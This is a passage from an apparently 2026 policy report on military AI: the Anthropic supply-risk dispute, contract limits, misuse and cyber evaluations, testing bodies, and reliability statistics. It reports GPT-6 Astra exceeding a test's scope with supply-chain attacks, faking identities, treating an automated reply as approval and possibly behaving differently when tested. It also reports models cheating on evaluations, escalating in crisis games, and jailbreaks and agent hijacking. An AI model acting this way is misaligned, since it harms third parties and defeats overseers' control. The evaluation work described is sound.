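Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a military operation, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If each of eight suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer would also have to know which model was behind a tool before using it.

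Commanders also need equipment that works when they call on it, and a supplier's refusal does the most damage when people have already built a plan around the tool. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

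For example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. The company may well have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer with only minutes to act would reasonably see having to call a supplier as asking for permission.

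Judges have been reluctant to intervene during a war. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department gets vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao stressed the models' unpredictability at the May hearing, and that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

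The black-box argument applies equally to the models the department has since put on classified networks. To single out Anthropic, the department has to argue that a company that objects to a use has more reason to interfere with it. That is plausible in general, but Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had tried to interfere or planned to.

### The case for suppliers' limits

A developer knows things about its model that the customer may not. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, then excluding that use is like setting a weight limit on a bridge. An engineer, though, can show the calculation behind a weight limit. Lin's order records that Anthropic based its view on training and testing, but gives no error rates. A supplier that wants officials to accept a limit on these grounds should give them the test results and agree with them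 on how well the model must perform for the limit to be lifted.

The argument from gaps in the law, by contrast, would still apply if models improved. Anthropic considers some surveillance wrong even if it is legal. It told the department that giving up the limits would contradict the company's founding purpose. A private firm can usually refuse work on such grounds, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

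Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the government may do after a refusal. Someone can believe that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI and still think that the department should simply have bought another model. Besides ending a purchase, a designation affects contractors that use the model in their work for the department. The department told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing rules seemed able to handle it.

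The penalty may also change what other suppliers tell the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members fear similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the penalty would discourage professional debate about the risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If raising an objection becomes dangerous, the department may learn about a model's weaknesses only after deploying it.

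Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was accurate, the exclusions would have restricted little of the department's ordinary work. They would matter in borderline cases, where the two sides disagree about what counts as mass surveillance or human involvement.

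### Testing "lawful" on purchased data

Suppose a defence intelligence office buys a year of location records for five million American phones from a data broker. The records carry no names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is fairly easy to link to a person. At an hour per phone, analysing them all would take 2,500 analysts a year of full-time work. A model might do it in days. In the past, this kind of surveillance took too much labour to be practical, even where it was legal.

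The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't read the decision as covering commercially available data. Intelligence agencies must follow other rules when handling information about Americans, including having an authorised purpose. But an office whose lawyers accept the agency's reading could treat buying such data as lawful, and a term allowing "any lawful use" would then let it run the model on the data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

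Parnell and Amodei could therefore both be right. Listening to millions of phone calls without a court's approval is illegal, but buying records about the same people may not be. Because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, an officer could not tell from the term alone which rule applies.

The other kinds of limit do better, but they also have problems. Anthropic's exclusion would probably bar the project, though the parties would still have to agree on whether tracking 500 people is "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's added clause mentions purchased data directly but covers only intentional surveillance. An analyst looking for one foreign agent who also collects data on 10,000 Americans could say that collecting the Americans' data was accidental, which is close to what Amodei feared. A refusal trained into the model might not work at all, since the model may receive only columns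 of coordinates and have no way to tell whose phones they came from.

### Testing "lawful" on weapons

"Any lawful use" can include a fully autonomous weapon, since no US statute forbids a weapon simply because no person approves each shot. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can revise it.

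Whether an attack is lawful depends partly on how well the system works. A drone's model might, for example, mistake one ambulance in 50 for an army truck (an illustrative figure). A commander who knew this and sent the drone into a city full of ambulances might well break the law, but using the same drone against ships far out at sea could be lawful. A lawyer can't judge whether a use is lawful without the error rate, which may change with the weather or the next version of the model. A contract that permits only lawful use therefore also needs to require someone to measure the errors for that use and give the results to the people who approve it.

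A complete exclusion avoids the question, but may rule out uses that many people would accept. For example, a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles may have no time for a person to approve each interception, and the missiles carry no people. The parties could write an exception for defence against uncrewed weapons into the contract, so that nobody would have to call for permission during an attack.

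Congress could also write either limit into law. The limit would then apply to every supplier's model, so the department couldn't avoid it by changing vendors, and elected representatives rather than a company would have set it.

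## Evaluating models for misuse and unsafe behaviour

Contract terms limit what staff may do with a model, but officials also need to know how much damage someone could do with it and whether it might do damage by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats these as separate dangers for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. Malicious people may use it for attacks, and it may take actions that nobody authorised.

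Evaluators measure the risk of misuse as uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have.

### Six steps of a misuse evaluation

1. Name the harmful act and the person who might attempt it. "Biological risk" is too vague to test, but evaluators can test whether somebody without laboratory training could produce a virus.
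2. Choose a comparison without AI, usually the same kind of person with an internet connection.
3. Draw out the model's full ability with tools, plenty of computing time and skilled instructions, since a determined attacker may have all of these.
4. Test the model with its safeguards off, to learn what it can do, and then with them on, to learn how well they hold.
5. Set a threshold, ideally before the test, that ties a result to a restriction.
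6. Decide whether to give access to everyone, to vetted users or to nobody.

The choice of actor affects the rest of the evaluation. Biosecurity specialists at first thought of language models as "raising the floor", because they give novices access to expert knowledge, and of specialised biological models as "raising the ceiling" for experts. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this division is breaking down, because a coding agent could help someone modify or build a harmful biological model. A test on novices would miss the risk of a coding agent being used in this way.

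If evaluators give a model too little computing time, it can look safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the usual limits on computing time changes which tasks agents can solve. Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to read records of the models' work as well as count successes.

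Evaluators turn safeguards off because attackers may get round them. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests) rose from minutes to several hours over a few model generations. Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test, with open internet access and some filters off, in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

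Safeguards can also fail in the software around a model, and a test of the model alone would miss such failures. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre found two security flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that when the centre combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could then have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites.

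Developers mostly set their own risk thresholds. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. For biology, there is no agreed limit on how much help a model should give a novice.

### Who tests, and whether they can stop a deployment

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.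 Developers often supply models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI depends on companies' consent. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised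 its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't check which tests it contained or what result would count as dangerous.

The centre has also become weaker. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A November Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, says it has $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent public reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the office could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and publishing the test results would let outsiders see whether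 findings had been altered or muted.

AISI, the British counterpart, has about eight times CAISI's budget and publishes much more. It isn't a regulator, and its arrangements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI are voluntary. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has the secrets needed to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. It controls who may see those secrets and what runs on its own systems.

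The Transformational AI Models Consortium, a group of laboratories and partners, builds the models for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. A department chart shows teams for "Safety and Security" and "Model Evaluation" within the consortium. It describes the teams as makers of reusable software components and doesn't mention any power to reject a model. Another department overview lists five teams that lead the mission's work across the laboratories. They cover data, infrastructure, models, challenges and partnerships, and none has safety in its title.

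| Body | Agreements with developers | Access to classified facts | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five named companies, all voluntary | Yes, with other agencies' experts | No |
| AISI | Voluntary, with at least four companies | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; extent not public | No |
| NNSA | Has worked with Anthropic on a nuclear filter | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Only on its own systems |
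| Genesis safety team | None made public | Not stated | No stated power |

None of them can stop a company from releasing a commercial model. An agency can refuse to install one, and the official who accepts the risk can demand test results first. If the developer won't share them, or CAISI won't publish them, that official may have to choose between waiting and trusting the company.

In the September 2026 White House accord, six companies promised controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, with outside audits, but the promise is voluntary (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI output on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

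### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most biology evaluations take place on a computer, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on people observed working in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

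The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content). Staff didn't teach participants the techniques, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only four participants with LLMs (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

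Other results favoured the LLM group. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with LLMs, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

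The trial doesn't show that the models were safe, because so few participants finished that the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. They had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the LLM group to finish. If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time.

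People more skilled at using LLMs might also have done better. Participants had four hours of training with LLMs, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

But the trial doesn't show a large uplift either. The pooled estimate is modest, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing the low completion rates. They also made the work easier than a real attempt by providing an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching them.

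The result for 2026 models could be higher or lower than 1.4. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available in its last weeks. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but that won't help much if most people fail because they lack manual skill. No comparable public trial of 2026 models seems to exist.

AISI has reported a larger effect on a different outcome. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so this result is compatible with the trial. AISI also reports that novices with an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

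AI agents can do computer-based work themselves instead of helping a novice do it. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with PhD biologists on some of the steps in assembling viral DNA. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

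There is less public evidence for chemistry than for biology. AISI found that some models outperform PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests in both fields, but a person would still have to obtain ingredients and handle them safely. Evaluators would need a trial like the one in biology, with harmless substitutes, to measure how much a model's knowledge helps.

In nuclear evaluations, developers can't judge many dangerous answers because the correct ones are secret, and NNSA can't simply send a company the secrets to test against. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified environment in 2024. It later wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear medicine or energy policy.

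Anthropic published the results in August 2025. On a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 per cent.

Finding no false alarms in a test doesn't rule them out. If testers try 200 harmless prompts (an illustrative number) and see no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Scientists at a weapons laboratory would set off more alarms than the public, because their ordinary work resembles what the filter looks for. A laboratory should test the filter on its own staff's questions before relying on it. The 96 per cent figure measures how well the filter recognises a topic. It doesn't show whether Claude would help anyone build a weapon, which would also require nuclear material.

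### Cyberattacks by a model working alone

In cyber tests, evaluators can let the model carry out the whole attack. AISI tests models on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

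AISI later built a harder cyber range, with stronger defences and no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

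The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the attack, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the range's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but said it didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test showed the models' ability, but AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much they would help a human attacker.

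### DeepSeek and models that anyone can download

Governments also test models they don't plan to use. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that produce its behaviour), anybody can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Such a model belongs in the comparison at step two because attackers already have access to it.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in their work. The American models performed better on most tasks, especially in software and cyber.

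An agency choosing an assistant should care most about the hijacking result, because an agent that obeys hidden instructions could leak the agency's data. The 94 per cent figure is less relevant to the agency's own risk, and it doesn't show how dangerous the answers were, since a weak model can comply and still give useless advice. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so it would help if another government repeated the tests.

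AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and another recent open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the open model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models. If the gap stays near half a year, restricting a closed model will mainly give defenders that much extra time.

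### Actions that nobody requested

In September 2026 AISI reported on a danger that doesn't require a malicious user. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI had given it a security test in a simulated environment. The test covered only certain software, and AISI watched whether the model attacked anything else.

Astra completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install, and is unrelated to the legal designation of Anthropic. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local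 systems were in scope, Astra still sometimes completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A laboratory whose agent must request approval should therefore have the software block the action until a named person answers.

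The 29.2 per cent doesn't predict how often Astra would do this on an agency's network. AISI had switched off the filters meant to stop such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This finding and AISI's can both be true, because OpenAI averaged over its own set of tests, whereas AISI concentrated on one kind of failure and used information from earlier incidents. An agency that plans to give a model security work should put more weight on AISI's result, because AISI's test is more like that work. Neither result is enough for a new kind of job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the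 absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### What public tests leave out

A scientist at a national laboratory may use the same model as the public with much more attached to it. The additions could change the result of a misuse evaluation in different ways:

- **Private data.** The Genesis platform is meant to connect data from the Energy Department and NNSA. An evaluator who tests the model without those records can't tell what it would infer from them, such as a sensitive fact that no single document contains.
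- **Specialised biological models.** Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body, explains how a general agent can choose the right tool, operate it and interpret its output for someone who lacks the training. RAND found that few benchmarks examine whether agents can do this.
- **Automated laboratories.** The novices in the 2025 trial had to do the work by hand. A robot does much of that work for the user, so their low completion rate can't reassure anyone who runs a robotic laboratory like PNNL's.

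A test of the whole system is missing. Evaluators could give the agent its real tools and a copy of the data, and ask it to pursue a harmless goal that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. They could then repeat the test without the data, then without the specialised model, then without the robot, to learn which makes the most difference. If most of the uplift came from one specialised model, the laboratory could restrict that model and leave the rest open.

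Removing dangerous data before training is another option. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for protein models with public weights and did little harm to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

### What refusals cost researchers

A model that refuses dangerous questions will also refuse some legitimate ones, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version of Claude. Public evaluations seldom report how much research is lost to these refusals, but a laboratory can estimate it.

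Suppose researchers at several laboratories send a model a million questions a month, two of which seek help with a weapon. A filter catches 95 per cent of harmful questions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. All the numbers here are illustrative. The filter flags about 10,000 questions a month, nearly all of them harmless. If it refuses them all and each refusal takes up 15 minutes of a researcher's time, researchers lose 2,500 hours a month, roughly the working time of 15 people. If reviewers check the flagged questions instead, at three minutes each, the work takes 500 hours a month, but researchers have to wait for an answer.

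Whether 2,500 hours is too much depends on what the two dangerous questions would have led to. An answer adds almost no risk if it only repeats a textbook, but many people could die if it fixes the last fault in a weapon. The filter also achieves little if the same person can get the answer from an open model at home, so it matters here too to compare the results with what people could do without the system.

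NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, proposes tiers based on the risk of the tool and the legitimacy of the user. A national laboratory could apply the idea like this:

| Work | Who gets access | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining published biology | Every platform user | Ordinary filter |
| Designing proteins with a specialised model | Vetted researchers with an approved project | Fewer refusals; the laboratory logs use |
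| Studying dangerous pathogens or toxins | A named team in an approved facility | Separate system; a second expert approves each experiment |

Under this arrangement, a filter designed for the public wouldn't block a virologist's approved project. But vetted experts are the people best able to misuse a powerful tool, so the laboratory has to keep monitoring them after checking their identity. Managed access is also weaker if coding agents can rebuild a restricted tool from a published paper, which AISI tested in October 2026. Where agents succeed, restricting the original tool will slow down fewer people, and controls on materials and laboratory equipment become more important.

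Governments may already help set such limits on commercial models. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government co-wrote the access programme for the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though a blog post is weak evidence of an official role.

The director of a laboratory with its own system could approve access for one combination of model, data and equipment, and list the changes that require a new evaluation. A chatbot that passed its evaluation as a reading assistant would then need another before anyone connected it to a robot.

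## Testing whether a military system works reliably

A model that passes a misuse evaluation may still do its job badly. A company might report that its software recognises 95 per cent of the tanks in a set of photographs. But in the field, a tired analyst has to use it over a slow connection on a cloudy day, while the enemy hides its tanks under nets. In operational testing, the intended users try the system under realistic conditions like these. The Pentagon's testers assess whether a system is effective, suitable (troops can run and maintain it), survivable and, for weapons, lethal.

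### From the developer's test to the retest

The developer tests the system first, using its own data and computers. The programme office then runs developmental tests, which check whether the system meets its specification and works with the department's sensors and networks. In operational tests, troops use the system on realistic missions. After an update, the programme office has to decide which tests to repeat.

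| Stage | Who runs it | Target-recognition model | Planning assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer test | The company | How often it labels the company's images correctly | Whether its plans respect stated limits, such as fuel | Whether it finishes tasks on a simulated network |
| Developmental test | The programme office, with the company | How often it is right on images the company has never seen | Whether it reads real maps and unit data correctly | Whether its permissions and stop command work |
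| Operational test | A service test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command | Whether crews find the right targets in time | Whether staffs plan better with it than without it | Whether it helps real users when connections fail or data is wrong |
| Retest | The programme office; the test organisation after a large change | Whether the new version has lost an old ability | Whether it still solves problems that it solved before | Whether new tools or permissions cause new failures |

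A system can do well at one stage of testing and badly at the next. For example, a planning assistant might write sound plans that take staff longer to check than writing their own would, and only an operational test would reveal this.

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has published guidance that divides testing into four parts: the model, its integration with other software, its fit with the people who use it, and its performance in operations. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test authority, issued a manual on AI-enabled systems in 2024. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that the manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise, a model could score well by memorizing the answers.

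Testers present their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for particular uses. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found no joint standard for how much evidence such a case needs. Each service decides how many trials are enough and which attacks to try. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy adapts it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers do not have to read the Air Force's results. Using those results could let them skip some basic tests, though they would still need some new ones because a turbine at sea wears differently. Congress told the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write a common framework for assessing models, including performance standards and test procedures.

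The GAO has found problems in the department's general test policy too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the policy wasn't fully consistent with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital copies of systems, and getting users' opinions throughout. The GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

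### How many clean trials are enough

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3 per cent. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures, which is close to 3/n.

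To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure. A system that failed 1 per cent of the time would have a probability of just under 0.05 (0.99²⁹⁹) of passing them all. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If testers plan in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the 1 per cent claim.

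A system that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 200 uses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74 per cent chance. An official who asks for proof of a 1 per cent failure rate therefore needs either a system that fails much less often than that or a budget for more trials.

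The formula also works only if the test images are independent, and images from drone video rarely are. If testers take 30 frames from each of ten flights, they have 300 images, but the frames from one flight share the same light, terrain and camera. In the worst case, the model gets all the frames from a flight right or all of them wrong. The test then has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

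DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports careful experimental design because it gets more information from fewer trials. It also supports combining data from separate tests. The department may lack the people to do this work. The report's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists software integration and data analysis among the skills testers need to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

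### Ten targets among a thousand objects

When targets are rare, a model with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a drone's camera captures 1,000 objects, of which ten are targets. A model that flags 95 per cent of targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 per cent of everything else (its specificity) would, on average, flag nine or ten targets and about 50 other objects, so more than 80 per cent of its alerts would be false.

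| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 9.5 |
| Other objects | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 |

On average, 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or 16 per cent, are correct. If the developer had tested the same model on 500 targets and 500 other objects, 95 per cent of its alerts would have been correct. A buyer therefore needs to know how common targets were in the test and how common they will be in use.

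In the drone example, the developer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.9 per cent to make 90 per cent of alerts correct. Adding a second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. With a second sensor that is equally accurate, about nine targets and 2.5 other objects would pass both checks, so 78 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct. However, the two checks together would miss one target in ten. An analyst who looks at an object only after software has drawn a box around it may not provide an independent check.

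### Conditions that the test left out

A distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was tested on. A model tested over desert in summer may fail over forest in winter, even after 299 clean trials. To support the 1 per cent claim separately for four kinds of terrain, testers need 299 clean trials on each, or 1,196 in total.

Simulation can supply cases that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, but someone has to check the simulation against reality. DOT&E reports that intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes. It also recommends investing in a credible simulated range for autonomous systems. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools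 for assessing AI-enabled systems are still emerging.

An enemy can create a shift on purpose. If it discovers a paint pattern that hides a truck from the model, it will paint every truck, and a failure rate that was below 1 per cent in random trials could approach 100 per cent. Hidden instructions in a captured document could similarly mislead a planning assistant. More random trials won't fix this, because the enemy doesn't choose its actions at random. Testers need a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with enough time and knowledge of the system to look for weaknesses. Testers should also report how much effort each attack took, because an attack that needs a year of access to the model is less worrying than one a soldier can carry out with a tin of paint.

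A US Senate committee's draft defence bill would have DOT&E make sure that the AI and autonomous systems it covers work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A frontier model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. AISI suspected this of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. A series of trials without failures would then show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Testers can make tests harder to detect by using records of real missions, with their untidy file names and missing entries, or by placing test cases among ordinary work. They can also add obvious signs of a test to half of the cases, chosen at random. If the model behaves better in those cases, its other test results are probably too favourable.

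### Language models in planning and crisis games

Testers can count the tanks that a detection system misses, but a planning system is harder to score because a planning problem often has no single right answer. Researchers have mostly studied language models in simulations, where they can at least repeat the same situation.

In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory had OpenAI's GPT-4 turn a written mission and terrain information into a course of action. They played out the plans in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to a military scenario and compared the results with those of software trained specifically for the game. GPT-4 produced workable plans much faster, and a person could correct them in ordinary language. But the game was a small battle with simple rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would plan for supply, weather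 or enemy deception.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries for 14 days, with the same model making decisions for all eight. It tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which an agency would be unlikely to buy.

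In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A planning assistant that seemed cautious in one test could therefore act quite differently after a small change to the scenario.

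Neither crisis study had people play the same games, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) did compare the two. The researchers gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is a problem for anyone using a model to predict how a particular enemy commander would behave.

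These games show that models can escalate, but they don't measure how often an officer would follow a model's advice to do so. To measure this, a command could randomly assign its planning teams to work with or without the assistant, insert a few dangerous suggestions into the assistant's output, and have experts who don't know which teams used it grade the final plans. With 20 teams in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference, so the command would have to repeat it during regular exercises. The GPT-4 results are also weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

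### Retesting after an update

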